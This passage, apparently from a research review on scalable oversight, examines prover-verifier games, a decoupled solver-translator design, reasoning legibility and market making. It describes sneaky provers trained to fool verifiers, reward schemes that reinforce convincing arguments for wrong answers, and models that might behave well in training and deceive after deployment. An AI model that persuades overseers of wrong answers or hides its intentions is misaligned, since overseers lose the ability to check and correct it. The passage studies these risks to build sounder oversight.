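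The design has a serious gap as a model for separating the proposer from the explainer. During training, the solution in the teacher's prompt is always correct, but in the division of labour described above, it would come from a proposer that is sometimes wrong. The teacher's reward rises with the probability the student assigns to whatever solution the prompt contains, so a teacher trained on a proposer's unverified solutions would learn to make students accept them even when they are wrong. The teacher would then have the same incentive to persuade, but its audience would be a student instead of a judge. The penalty for implausible steps offers some protection, since an argument for a wrong answer often needs a step that doesn't follow, but it offers little if the student is prone to the same mistake.

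Closing the gap requires including wrong solutions in the training data and rewarding the explainer for helping the student reject them as well as accept the right ones. A trained verifier can take the student's place here.

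## Rewriting a fixed answer so that a weaker checker can verify it

A verifier is a model trained on right and wrong examples to estimate whether a written solution is correct. Like the student model, it can score thousands of explanations with little compute. But an explainer rewarded according to the verifier's score has an incentive to persuade the verifier, just as it would with a human judge. Prover-verifier games keep this incentive but train the verifier against deliberate deception until, ideally, only a correct solution can convince it.

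### Games between a prover and a verifier

The idea comes from interactive proofs, a part of complexity theory in which a powerful but untrustworthy prover tries to convince a weaker, trustworthy verifier that the answer to some question is yes. The verifier's procedure must be complete, meaning that some prover can always convince the verifier whenever the answer is yes, and sound, meaning that no prover can whenever the answer is no.

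Theorists design the verifier's checks by hand, but *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) lets neural networks discover them. Training rewards the verifier for answering correctly and the prover for getting the verifier to say yes, whether or not that is correct. In one task, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus, and the verifier learned to look there. If the image had no plus, the prover sent the coordinates of the most plausible patch and the verifier rejected it. The prover's only incentive is to persuade, but this does no harm because the verifier can check the location itself.

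Whether we can expect training to reach such an arrangement depends on which player has to anticipate the other. In a Stackelberg game, the leader picks a strategy first, anticipating the follower's best response. Anil and colleagues proved that if the verifier leads and picks its strategy before it receives the question, the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound arrangements.

This fails if the prover moves first. Suppose half the images contain a plus. Any message that depends on the truth helps the verifier reject the images without one, and the prover's loss is high when the verifier confidently rejects an image. The prover therefore does best by sending messages that carry no information, which leaves the verifier guessing at 50%. Anil and colleagues call this "flood-the-zone", after the disinformation tactic. If the two players move at the same time, the good arrangements are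 still equilibria, but so is one in which the verifier ignores the prover.

In their simulations, verifiers trained against a persuading prover stayed reliable even when the researchers froze them and optimised messages directly to fool them, while verifiers trained with a fully cooperative prover were easy to deceive. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) later put several such games into one framework and tested them on a toy graph problem and on checking code with language models.

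### Helpful and sneaky provers

A yes-or-no question leaves the prover nothing to propose. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the game to school mathematics, where the prover must find the answer and write a solution that the verifier can check. A single system therefore both proposes and explains. They call a solution "legible" if a reader can check it reliably.

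The prover was a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and a prompt told it to be either helpful or sneaky. In the main experiment the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. Each round began with training a new verifier on a balanced mixture of right and wrong solutions, written by the starting model and by the provers of earlier rounds. A new prover then learned by reinforcement learning. For each problem it wrote a batch of solutions, and the researchers measured each one's convincingness as the verifier's score minus the batch average. The rewards were:

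| Solution | Helpful role | Sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, above-average convincingness | + convincingness | − convincingness |
| Wrong, above-average convincingness | − convincingness | + convincingness |
| Below-average convincingness | −1 | −1 |

A round ended when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones. Those wrong solutions went into the next verifier's training data, so the same tricks stopped working. The sneaky prover needed more and more training steps to find new ones. Kirchner and colleagues also attacked the verifiers with separately trained sneaky provers. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute, though a verifier with a thousandth remained vulnerable until the fifth round.

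The flat penalty in the last row departs from the theory, which requires that a solution that fits the assigned role always earn more than one that doesn't. Kirchner and colleagues chose it to prioritize convincingness over the role, because a reward closer to the theory worked worse. With that reward, the helpful and sneaky provers quickly settled into different styles, which a verifier can tell apart without learning anything about mathematics.

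They also tried rewarding the prover only for the verifier's score, so that its sole incentive was to persuade. Provers trained this way learned to exploit the verifier, and the researchers ran each round until fewer than 20% of the solutions were correct. Feeding the failures back to the next verifier generally made it harder to fool. In a small pilot, however, people did not become significantly better at judging the solutions from one round to the next.

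The main human test used 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was valid. For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to reach correct answers. It did very well at the mathematics, but its solutions grew longer, included several approaches to each problem and became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging less optimised ones.

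With the game, the contractors became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the starting model's, although the helpful prover was much better at mathematics. This is the paper's most useful result for designing an explainer, because it means a small model can stand in for a person during training. The sneaky solutions also seemed to become harder for people to catch, but that finding comes from the same pilot, in which ten contractors saw the rounds in order over a month and may have learned or tired.

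A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute made training unstable and led to poor solutions. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier like itself, though they couldn't rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause.

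### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was less accurate than the one trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax, borrowing from *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022), which defines a performance tax as the performance a system loses by being made safer. Later work reports accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other. The original paper shows them only in a plot, but these figures fit OpenAI's statement that the game achieved half the gain from training for correctness alone, if the starting model scored about 40%.

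A tax of that size would discourage developers from using the method. Kirchner and colleagues thought their measurement might be too pessimistic, because they had used the same text as both the model's reasoning and the reader's explanation. A model reasons better when it can write whatever helps it, but a reader wants something tidier. They suggested training one model to reason as accurately as possible and a second to turn that reasoning into a justification people can follow. They also feared that pressuring a model to make its reasoning readable might teach it to hide its intentions, and using a second model would avoid this.

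### The decoupled game

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, built this second model. They call the proposer a solver and the explainer a translator, and their game has four parts:

1. The solver learns to reach correct final answers, with no reward for clarity. Kim and Lee then freeze it.
2. The faithful translator receives the problem and the solver's solution, and rewrites the solution without changing its final answer.
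3. The sneaky translator receives the same material plus the true answer, and writes a convincing solution that ends in a wrong one. Without the true answer, it would have to solve the problem itself to avoid being right by accident.
4. The verifier reads the problem and one translation, and gives a score *v* between 0 and 1 for how likely the translation is to be correct.

Kim and Lee also changed the definition of completeness. Kirchner and colleagues had required the prover to be right every time. In the decoupled game, the verifier has to accept any faithful translation whose answer is correct, but the solver doesn't always have to be right. This is more realistic because a system can explain its correct answers well and still get other problems wrong.

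The verifier's reward is

*R*ᵥ = −½ E[ *ℓ*(*v*(faithful translation), correct) + *ℓ*(*v*(sneaky translation), correct) ]

where "correct" is 1 if that translation's answer is right and 0 if it isn't, and *ℓ* is a penalty that is zero only when the score matches. The translator plays the two roles equally often, and its reward is

*R*ₜ = ½ E[ *r*(*v*(faithful translation), faithful) + *r*(*v*(sneaky translation), wrong) ]

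Here "faithful" is 1 if the translation keeps the solver's answer, and "wrong" is 1 if the sneaky translation's answer is incorrect. The function *r* must give a higher reward to a translation that does its assigned job than to one that doesn't, whatever the verifier's scores. Among translations that do their job, the reward must increase with the score.

By Theorem 1, in the version where the verifier leads, the verifier and the translators are in equilibrium if and only if three conditions hold. The faithful translator must always keep the solver's answer, the verifier must fully accept every correct faithful translation, and the verifier must give a score of zero to every wrong solution that anyone could write.

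The proof has two directions. Suppose first that all three properties hold. When the solver is right, the faithful translator gets the maximum score. When the solver is wrong, the faithful translator scores zero, but any other translation with the same answer would also score zero, and changing the answer would score lower. The sneaky translator cannot score above zero on any problem. The verifier makes no mistakes, so no player gains by changing strategy.

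In equilibrium, a verifier that leads makes no errors on the translations it receives, because it could have chosen to be a perfect classifier. It therefore accepts every correct one. It must also give every wrong solution a score of zero, since otherwise the sneaky translator could earn more by switching to a wrong solution that scored above zero. No translator alters the solver's answer, because it could earn more by keeping it.

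The second half assumes that a perfect classifier is available to the verifier, which is a lot to assume about a weak checker. A verifier that could solve every problem unaided would satisfy the theorem by comparing final answers, without reading the reasoning. The theorem therefore shows that the rewards encourage the intended behavior when the verifier is capable enough, but not that the translations are easy to follow.

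### The translator's reward when the solver is wrong

The split removes one part of the incentive to persuade. In the earlier example, a solver rewarded only for correctness offers solution A, which is more likely to be right, instead of B, which is easier to argue for. The translator loses reward if it changes the answer, which discourages it from substituting B.

The translator's own incentive is less satisfactory, because the theorem's reward increases with the verifier's score for its translation even when the solver is wrong. Kim and Lee acknowledge in their proof that when the solver is wrong, both translators are "performing the role of tricking the verifier into accepting incorrect answers". Even the faithful translator then has to defend a wrong answer. Its arguments do no harm at equilibrium, but only because the verifier there is perfectly sound.

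*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* distinguishes guarantees that hold against every strategy a prover might use from those that limit only the average error. The theorem offers the first kind, but a verifier trained on samples can at best have been shown to meet the second. In Kim and Lee's experiment, a round of translator training stopped early once the sneaky translator's average score overtook the faithful translator's on problems that the solver had got right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* also describes an alternative called Self-Proving Models, in which a hand-written verifier questions the trained model about each answer. Soundness then holds against every prover, but only for problems where someone can write such a verifier.

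For the actual training, Kim and Lee used a different reward, adapted from the one in the table above. The translator writes four translations of the same solution. The researchers convert the verifier's scores to log-odds, subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation. The faithful translator's reward then depends on whether the solver was right:

- A translation that changes the answer earns −2.
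- A faithful translation with a score at or below the average earns −2.
- A faithful translation with an above-average score earns its standardised score if the solver was right, and minus that score if the solver was wrong.

The third rule reverses the incentive to persuade when the answer is wrong. It also means that the training requires problems with known answers, which the faithful translator itself never sees. Suppose the verifier gives four faithful translations scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2:

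| Verifier's score | Standardised score | Reward if the solver was right | Reward if the solver was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.40 | 1.40 | −1.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| 0.4 | −0.53 | −2 | −2 |
| 0.2 | −1.26 | −2 | −2 |

If the solver was right, the most convincing translation gets the highest reward, as intended. If the solver was wrong, the translation that scored 0.2 should get the highest reward, since it is the least likely to mislead anyone. Instead it gets the flat penalty, and the highest reward goes to the translation that scored just above the average.

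Kim and Lee's training method weakens the reversal further. It compares each reward with the average of the other three and makes the translation more likely if the difference is positive. In the last column, the differences are +0.07, +1.40, −0.73 and −0.73. Training therefore slightly reinforces even the most convincing argument for the wrong answer and discourages the two unconvincing arguments.

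This holds for any set of scores. With four translations, none can be more than about 1.73 standard deviations above the average, so an above-average translation of a wrong answer always loses less than the flat 2. The rule as printed therefore never gives an advantage to being less convincing than average. It only reduces the reward for being much more convincing.

The same kind of penalty is less harmful in Kirchner and colleagues' game, because a helpful prover that gets a problem wrong can learn to solve it correctly. The translator has to keep the wrong answer, so it can change only how good that answer looks.

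The flat penalty also breaks both conditions of the theorem, so the theorem doesn't apply to the reward Kim and Lee used. A translation that keeps the answer but scores below average gets the same reward as one that changes the answer, and a translation with a higher score sometimes gets a lower reward.

An obvious fix would be to reward each faithful translation of a wrong answer with the negative of its standardised score, so that the one scored 0.2 would receive +1.26. The translator would then have an incentive to write badly whenever it judged the solver's answer likely to be wrong. That could help the verifier, but the translator would be conveying its own assessment of the answer through its writing style. A critic could state that assessment directly, without rewriting the answer.

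Even a perfect reversal would help only as far as the translator can recognise the solver's mistakes. If the translator assigns probability *p* to the solver being right, its expected reward for an above-average translation is (2*p* − 1) times the translation's standardised score. At *p* = 0.9 the translator still gets 80% of the reward for being convincing, and being more convincing lowers its expected reward only when *p* is below 0.5. A translator that misses the same errors as the solver will therefore argue confidently for them.

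### What the experiment found

Kim and Lee trained solvers and translators from Llama-2-7b-chat, a model from 2023, and verifiers from the smaller Qwen2-1.5B. The problems came from GSM8K-Aug, an enlarged set of school mathematics questions. They used 8,000 for the solver and translators and another 8,000 for the verifier, drew 16 solver solutions for each problem, and ran eight rounds. They then measured accuracy on 1,024 new problems:

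| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver and faithful translator (decoupled) | 56.9% |
| One prover trained for both (coupled) | 22.3% |

The faithful translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases. The sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier had become harder to fool.

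The design nearly guarantees the accuracy result. Kim and Lee give the faithful translator the solver's final answer and instruct it to end with that answer, so high faithfulness shows mainly that the model can copy a number. It doesn't show that the translator kept the solver's reasoning. The prompt includes an instruction to present the solver's own argument, but the reward checks only the answer, so a translator could replace a muddled argument with a neater one that the solver never used.

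The comparison with the coupled prover probably exaggerates the tax. Kim and Lee point out that their coupled prover had to write its proof without reasoning first, and that this could be another main cause of its low accuracy. In the decoupled system, the solver does that reasoning. Their version of the coupled game also differed from the original in its models, training algorithm and verifier loss function. They stopped it at round four, after the sneaky prover had failed to catch up with the helpful one. A fairer test would let one model reason privately and then write a separate proof. If that model kept its accuracy, the gain would come from separating the reasoning from the proof, and a second model might not be necessary.

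The translator may look safer than it is, because it probably had relatively little practice with wrong solutions during training. The solver and the translators trained on the same problems, so the solver was probably right more often on those than on new ones. On the test set, the solver was wrong 43% of the time.

The design is meant to answer whether the translations are easier to check, but Kim and Lee didn't test this on people. They observe that the faithful translations became shorter and more structured, but their own example gives some reason to doubt that this makes them easier to check. In the example, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem asks for the total. The translation from the eighth round states that 42 books went out yesterday, works out that 126 went out today, and then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition, which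 both the solver's solution and the first translation had included.

The sneaky translation from the same round takes the same two steps and stops at 126. The correct and incorrect proofs are nearly identical apart from their final numbers, and a reader has to supply the missing step to tell which is right. This is only one easy example, but it shows that what satisfies a verifier can differ from what helps a person. The translator and the verifier learn from each other over many rounds, and no part of their rewards depends on a human reader. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, the benefit carried over to people, but the models were much stronger and the reward also depended on correct answers. We don't yet know whether it carries over here.

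### Accuracy and legibility in reasoning models

Evidence from other models suggests that accuracy and legibility are often, but not always, somewhat in tension. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected about 84,000 pieces of written reasoning from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They cut the reasoning off at various points and gave the partial reasoning to two small models to finish. The reasoning counted as legible if the small models often reached the right answer.

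Across the 12 models, the more accurate ones tended to be less legible, but the correlation was modest (−0.39). The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, solved 81% of the problems and ranked 11th in legibility. Kimi-K2-Thinking, which tied for third in accuracy at 70%, ranked first. None of these models was trained to be legible, so the pattern shows what happens when developers reward only correct answers, not how much accuracy models would lose if developers deliberately tried to make them legible.

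Roytburg and colleagues then asked small models to judge whether complete pieces of reasoning were correct. On mathematics, the small models did much better with the more legible reasoners. Their F1 score for catching natural mistakes was 0.47 with GPT-OSS-120B, 0.63 with the smaller and less accurate GPT-OSS-20B, and 0.80 with Kimi-K2-Thinking. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of errors a checker finds with the share of the errors it reports that are real. So a more accurate proposer can be harder to supervise on the problems it gets wrong, which is where a translator would be most valuable.

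*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all report on the legibility of their models' reasoning but define it differently. It proposes a score from 0 to 4 for whether a person could follow the reasoning without outside help. That would detect reasoning that has drifted away from ordinary language, but a good sneaky solution, which is wrong but easy to follow, would score well. Kirchner and colleagues' test, in which people have to tell right solutions from wrong ones, comes closer to what a judge needs.

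On the science questions, Roytburg and colleagues found that more legible reasoning didn't make the small models better at spotting mistakes, once they had accounted for its length. They think the small models lacked the necessary knowledge. A checker can redo a sum that a translator has set out clearly, but clearer writing doesn't help it verify a step that depends on a chemistry fact it doesn't know.

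## Market making: one model predicts the judgement, another supplies the arguments

A translator still earns its reward by convincing a verifier. In market making, the design Nandi's 2020 post referred readers to, reward no longer depends on convincing a verifier. Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) proposes training one model, M, to predict what the judge will eventually believe, and another, Adv, to write arguments that change the prediction. M writes no arguments, and Adv earns the same reward whether it moves the prediction up or down.

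### Four rounds of training

For a yes-or-no question, training goes as follows:

1. M reads the question and any arguments so far, and predicts the probability *p*ₜ that the judge will give to "yes" at the end.
2. Adv, which can consult M, writes an argument that should move M's next prediction as far as possible from *p*ₜ.
3. The argument joins the transcript, and the process repeats until M's predictions stop changing or a set number of rounds has passed.
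4. The judge reads all the arguments and gives a final probability, *q*.

A simple way to write the losses that training tries to reduce is

M's loss in round *t* = −*q* ln *p*ₜ − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*ₜ)

Adv's loss in round *t* = −|*p*ₜ₊₁ − *p*ₜ|

M's loss is the log score with its sign reversed and the judge's final opinion, *q*, in place of the real outcome. It is lowest when M predicts exactly *q*. Adv's loss is lower the further M's prediction moves from one round to the next, in either direction. The final round has no next prediction, so Adv's loss uses *q* instead.

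The bankruptcy forecast shows how this works. Suppose M is only partly trained and takes each argument at face value. With invented numbers, four rounds might look like this:

| Round | M's prediction | Adv's next argument | M's loss | Adv's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | The supplier has missed a loan payment | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 40% | The bank has extended the loan | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 20% | A photograph shows the supplier's car park empty | 0.50 | 0.06 |
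| 4 | 26% | The photograph dates from a public holiday | 0.51 | 0.06 |

The judge reads all four arguments and settles on 20%. Adv still earns 0.30 for mentioning only the missed payment, but it now earns another 0.20 if it also mentions the extension.

Adv also earns a reward for the misleading photograph, and it keeps that 0.06 even after exposing its own trick in round 4. Because the photograph moved M away from the judge's final view and increased M's loss, training eventually teaches M to ignore empty car parks, and such photographs then earn nothing. Misleading arguments therefore earn rewards until M learns to predict the correction, which it can do only if some later argument supplies one.

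A fully trained M should predict 20% before Adv writes anything. The developers then deploy M and discard Adv, which Hubinger expects to have little further use because its best argument changes whenever training updates M. The user gets a forecast of what they would conclude after hearing all the relevant arguments, without having to hear any of them. For this to work, M needs roughly the same information as Adv. If M has no information about whether the supplier has missed a payment, it can only average over the conclusions the judge might reach.

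The name comes from prediction markets, in which people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens. M is like a market maker, who posts the price, and Adv is like a trader who can change how likely the event is. Suppose a "yes" share costs *p* and the trader can change the probability to *r*. If *r* is higher than *p*, the trader buys "yes". Each dollar buys 1/*p* shares worth *r* each, for an expected profit of (*r* − *p*)/*p*. If *r* is lower, the trader buys "no" and expects (*p* − *r*)/(1 − *p*). Either way, the profit grows with the distance between *r* and *p*. If the price doesn't move even with such a trader in the market, it must already reflect anything the trader could do. In market making, the trader's actions are arguments and the probability is the judge's opinion, so a stable prediction should be one that no further argument would change.

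For open-ended questions, M predicts a probability distribution over the final answers the judge might write. In principle, this covers every persuasive position, while a debate covers only the two that the debaters defend.

Unlike a single system that both proposes and explains solutions, the deployed model, M, has no incentive to persuade. If someone asks M whether solution B is correct, M isn't rewarded for making B sound good. Adv does learn to sway opinion, but it isn't rewarded more for one conclusion than another, and users never interact with it. The drawback is that users don't get an explanation. Hubinger concedes that a bare yes or no might not be very useful, especially since M will certainly get some answers wrong. The open-ended version can write out reasons, but they would be the reasons M predicts the judge would end up giving.

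### Paying a liar to change your mind

Hubinger found that the proposal closely resembled an older one for human informants, Katja Grace's *How to buy a truth from a liar*. In Grace's scenario, a client wants to know whether to follow a plan, but the informant who has the evidence is untrustworthy. The client can verify any evidence the informant shows, but the informant chooses what to show and could probably argue for either side. Grace suggests paying the informant every time the client changes their mind within a set period.

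If the client were about to end up with the wrong conclusion, the informant could collect one more payment by revealing the rest of the evidence. The most profitable strategy therefore leaves the client with the conclusion that the full evidence supports, though the client may not have seen all of it. The client could cheat by hiding a change of mind. To prevent this, Grace suggests that the client commit to acting, or betting, on their official opinion when the period ends.

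Market making doesn't need that commitment, because anyone can see M's predictions. But it loses a safeguard, because Adv can write false things, while Grace's informant can withhold evidence but not fake it.

Both schemes also have trouble with an arguer that plans ahead. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano eventually judged Grace's scheme untenable because the informant could earn the most by splitting the evidence into arbitrarily small pieces. Suppose Adv has four equally strong facts, two on each side, and M starts at 50%. One favourable fact moves M to 88%, and both together move it to 98%. If Adv maximises its reward for the current round, it reveals both favourable facts at once and earns 0.48, then reveals both unfavourable ones in the next round and earns another 0.48. If it plans ahead, it alternates between the two sides, moving M from 50% to 88% and back twice, and earns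 1.52, while the judge takes four rounds instead of two to learn the same facts.

Hubinger's solution is to make Adv myopic, so that it optimises only the current round's reward. M has to be myopic too. During training, Adv responds to M's predictions, so they affect which arguments the judge reads and therefore the opinion M has to forecast. If M also optimised for later rounds, it could steer the conversation towards an opinion that is easy to predict, much as the predictor in the medical example steered the doctor towards the worse treatment.

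Hubinger also worries about a model that behaves well in training so that developers will deploy it, and then behaves differently. Such a plan spans many steps, so a model that optimises only its current step has no reason to form one. Debaters have to plan several moves ahead within a debate, so an inspector would need to check that their planning stops when the debate ends. In market making, any planning beyond the current step would be a warning sign, which Hubinger suspects is considerably easier to detect.

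To enforce myopia, Hubinger would have the judge use M's answers to help examine both models for signs of planning, and would add the result to each model's loss. M would then be helping to check itself, which is a concern if M is the faulty model.

The main defence against lies is cross-examination, which Hubinger borrows from work on debate. Each argument comes with a frozen copy of the Adv that wrote it. In a later round, Adv can question that copy to find contradictions, or use transparency tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to look for signs that the copy was lying. Exposing a lie should swing M's prediction back and earn Adv a large reward. If this always happened, lies would never affect the final answer, M would learn to discount them, and Adv would stop telling them. This requires tools that can catch the lies, and exposing an old lie must move M further than telling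 a new one, since Adv writes whatever moves the prediction most. Hubinger adds that cross-examination does nothing to stop M itself from becoming deceptive.

### Whether the settled opinion is right

Readers of the post raised several objections, and Hubinger answered many of them at length.

A judge's opinion can settle for bad reasons. One commenter imagined that Adv's first message manipulates the judge into adopting an extreme opinion and ignoring everything that follows. M's predictions would settle immediately, and Adv would get the maximum possible reward for that round. The commenter added that debate seems to have the same problem. Hubinger accepts that some bad arguments may be more convincing than any good one, even after the judge has heard every counterargument. He thinks, though not strongly, that market making probably works better against such arguments than debate does because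 it isn't limited to two sides.

In a related example, a judge wants to know the sum of 100 numbers. Adv reports that two numbers it picked at random were 20 and 30, so the total should be about 2,500. In fact those two were among the largest, and the total is about 1,000. Hubinger replied that a later argument can undo the effect of a misleading one, so Adv gains nothing from such tricks in the long run. The commenter who gave the example answered that this works only if all the arguments fit into the conversation.

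Some questions may take far longer to settle than any M saw in training. Another commenter compared these to asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. People have argued about it for centuries without reaching a stable answer, and the person's opinion after a few rounds would depend mostly on their background and psychology. Hubinger would run the training conversations until M's predictions converge, rather than for a fixed number of rounds, but said that nobody can yet tell what M would do with a question that needs more time than any in training. Hubinger guessed that M would turn out deceptive if developers simply scaled up current methods. Hubinger presents market making as a good target for training but doesn't claim to know how to make a model reliably pursue it.

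### How much a limited judge can learn

A commenter comparing market making with debate pointed out that a debate judge only has to recognise which of two arguments is better, whereas a market-making judge has to reach the right answer from the arguments.

Suppose the judge can add only two numbers at a time and wants the sum of 1,024 numbers. In a debate, one side states the total and the sum of each half. An opponent who disputes the total has to say which half is wrong, and the debate moves to that half. After ten such steps the dispute concerns a single number, which the judge can look up. In market making, no opponent accepts one half by disputing only the other, so the judge has no reason to trust Adv's claim about either half and needs to go through all 1,023 additions. The commenter matched debate to the complexity class PSPACE and market making to NP, which is probably much smaller.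 NP contains the problems for which a computer can quickly check a "yes" answer given the right evidence.

Hubinger replied that market making can solve the problem immediately if Adv is allowed to cite M's predictions. Adv can then argue that the total is *z* because M predicts *x* for the first half and *y* for the second, and *x* + *y* = *z*. The judge can check that addition and ignores every other kind of argument. For a list containing one number, the judge can look the number up, so Adv could profit from any mistake M made there. If Adv has nothing left to exploit, M must therefore be right about single numbers. M must also be right about pairs, because Adv could otherwise profit by adding two correct numbers, and the same reasoning extends to lists of four, eight and eventually 1,024.

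Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) extends this proof to much harder problems. It shows that if the models are optimal and the judge follows the right strategy, market making can solve every problem in EXP, the class of problems a computer can solve in an exponential number of steps, which includes all of PSPACE. If arguments can contain pointers to texts too long for the judge to read, it can solve every problem that a computer can solve. Hubinger's *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, posted a few days later, shows that amplification can also solve every problem in EXP. In amplification, a person answers questions with help from a model, while the model learns to imitate the person's answers.

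These proofs describe models that no developer can build. A commenter on the complexity post pointed out that physical machines almost certainly cannot solve all the problems in these classes efficiently, so an argument about optimal models doesn't show that real ones are safe. Another replied that knowing a method would work with unlimited training is still useful, and that such results had increased their trust in other training methods.

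Small mistakes by M are a more practical worry, because they accumulate as the sums get longer. If each of the 1,023 additions had a one-in-a-thousand chance of introducing an error, and nothing caught the errors, the total would be right only 36% of the time. Training would then often reward M for predicting a wrong sum.

The proof also needs every claim to rest on simpler ones. The commenter who raised the original objection gave an example in which two claims rest on each other. Adv argues that 8 − 5 = 2 because M's answer to 2 + 5 is 8. When someone asks about 2 + 5, Adv argues that it equals 8 because M's answer to 8 − 5 is 2. Each step is valid algebra, and if the equations were too long for the judge to check directly, M could keep giving both false answers indefinitely. In a debate, the judge sees the whole chain of reasoning, so the opponent can point out the circle if it is short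 enough.

Hubinger answered that, for any question a computer could answer, a judge can in theory insist on arguments that always move to simpler claims. The commenter doubted that people could do this in practice, and compared it to saying that a person could in theory write down a perfect reward. It is far less obvious which claims are simpler in ethics or economic policy than in arithmetic. Still, the commenter thought that true claims may have so many arguments behind them that one will usually break the circle. Both wanted to see experiments.

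### The coin-flip problem

The same commenter also doubted that training would reach a stable answer. Suppose 60 of 100 coins have landed heads. M and Adv can see all the coins, but the judge can look at only one at a time. The judge estimates the total number of heads as the heads seen so far plus half the number of unseen coins, so the estimate starts at 50.

In each round, Adv reveals a coin at random. This moves the estimate up or down by 0.5, and because M cannot predict which coin will come next, Adv can expect a reward every time. After ten rounds the judge has typically seen six heads and estimates 6 + 45 = 51. So even if M has the true number, 60, it does best by predicting about 51. If there were enough rounds to reveal every coin, M could report 60 from the start, but then Adv would earn nothing. The commenter suspected that Adv would learn to stay silent sometimes so that M could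 never predict the final answer with certainty.

Hubinger objected that such an Adv would not be myopic in the required sense. A myopic Adv takes M as it is and chooses the best argument for the current round, ignoring how its own behaviour has affected what M learned. The commenter asked how to train an Adv like that. Hubinger replied that some ordinary training methods create no incentive against this kind of myopia, but that guaranteeing it would require the oversight and transparency tools described above, and nobody knows whether those would work.

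The commenter remained unconvinced and thought the scheme breaks here. In debate, one side's gain is the other's loss, so there are proofs that two copies of a model trained against each other will converge to an equilibrium. Market making isn't a game of that kind, because Adv is supposed to ignore the future even though its arguments determine what it faces in the next round. Hubinger's definition seems to rule out the deliberate silences, but it doesn't help when time is short, because a judge who has only ten rounds sees only ten coins, however myopic Adv is.

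### Prompted models in both roles

Early implementations left out the training, and therefore the incentives it would create. *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (Holmes, 2024) showed that openly available language models could play the two roles, but did not yet implement the steps that would update the models.

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, ran the procedure on a larger scale with 16 models from three families. In each run, the same model played both M and Adv. M gave a claim, its reasoning and a probability, and Adv then wrote a one-sentence argument to change the probability as much as possible. The run ended after ten judgements by M, or earlier if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of one another.

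No human took part, and M wasn't predicting anyone's opinion. It gave its own answer to each question, and Gho and colleagues compared the accuracy of its last answer with that of its first. The questions tested common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), everyday moral dilemmas (Scruples), general knowledge (CommonsenseQA 2.0), and moral intuitions and fairness (two parts of a dataset called ETHICS). Average changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

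| Model family | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS, moral intuitions | ETHICS, fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (5 models) | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen (7 models) | +6.1 | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.0 | +10.0 |
| Llama (4 models) | +5.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

(For the GPT models on fairness, Gho and colleagues print an average of −1.0, but their five individual results average −0.3.)

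Results varied a lot around these averages. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and dataset, including 11 of 25 for the GPT models and 9 of 20 for the Llama models, but never by more than about 3.5 points. Among the Qwen models, only the smallest lost accuracy on any dataset, and the 14-billion-parameter version gained 20 points on the fairness questions. Most of the Llama gain on TruthfulQA came from the largest model, which improved by 17 points, while the other three improved by 1 point on average. Gho and colleagues found that mid-sized models tended to benefit most. They suggest that small models cannot make good use of the arguments and that large ones have less room for improvement.

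The experiment shows that models often give better answers after considering arguments against their first one. Gho and colleagues also report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate. But the experiment doesn't show that the arguments need to come from a second role, because it compared the results with a single first answer and not with a model that could reconsider by itself the same number of times. The stopping rule was also loose. It would count probabilities of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.64 as settled, although they fall on both sides of 0.5.

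More importantly, the experiment didn't test whether rewarding Adv for moving the prediction leads to honest arguments. Adv received no reward and was instructed not to make up information. Gho and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed good faith on both sides, and that an Adv trying to change the prediction as much as possible might argue deceptively. The main worry about market making is what Adv would learn over many rounds of training, which an experiment with prompted models cannot show.

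### Valuing each message in hindsight

In market making, Adv keeps its reward for a misleading argument even when a later argument exposes it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a marginal-value mechanism that takes the reward back in that case. It doesn't need a separate predictor, because the judge assesses the value of the arguments.

Several copies of the same model, all with the same knowledge, take turns to give the judge a piece of information or to say nothing. After each message, the judge notes what they would now choose. The process ends when the next copy expects that anything it could add would earn less than silence. The judge then looks back with all the information in hand and estimates how much each message improved the decision:

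reward for message *n* = E[*U*(choice after message *n*) − *U*(choice before it) | all messages] − cost of message *n*

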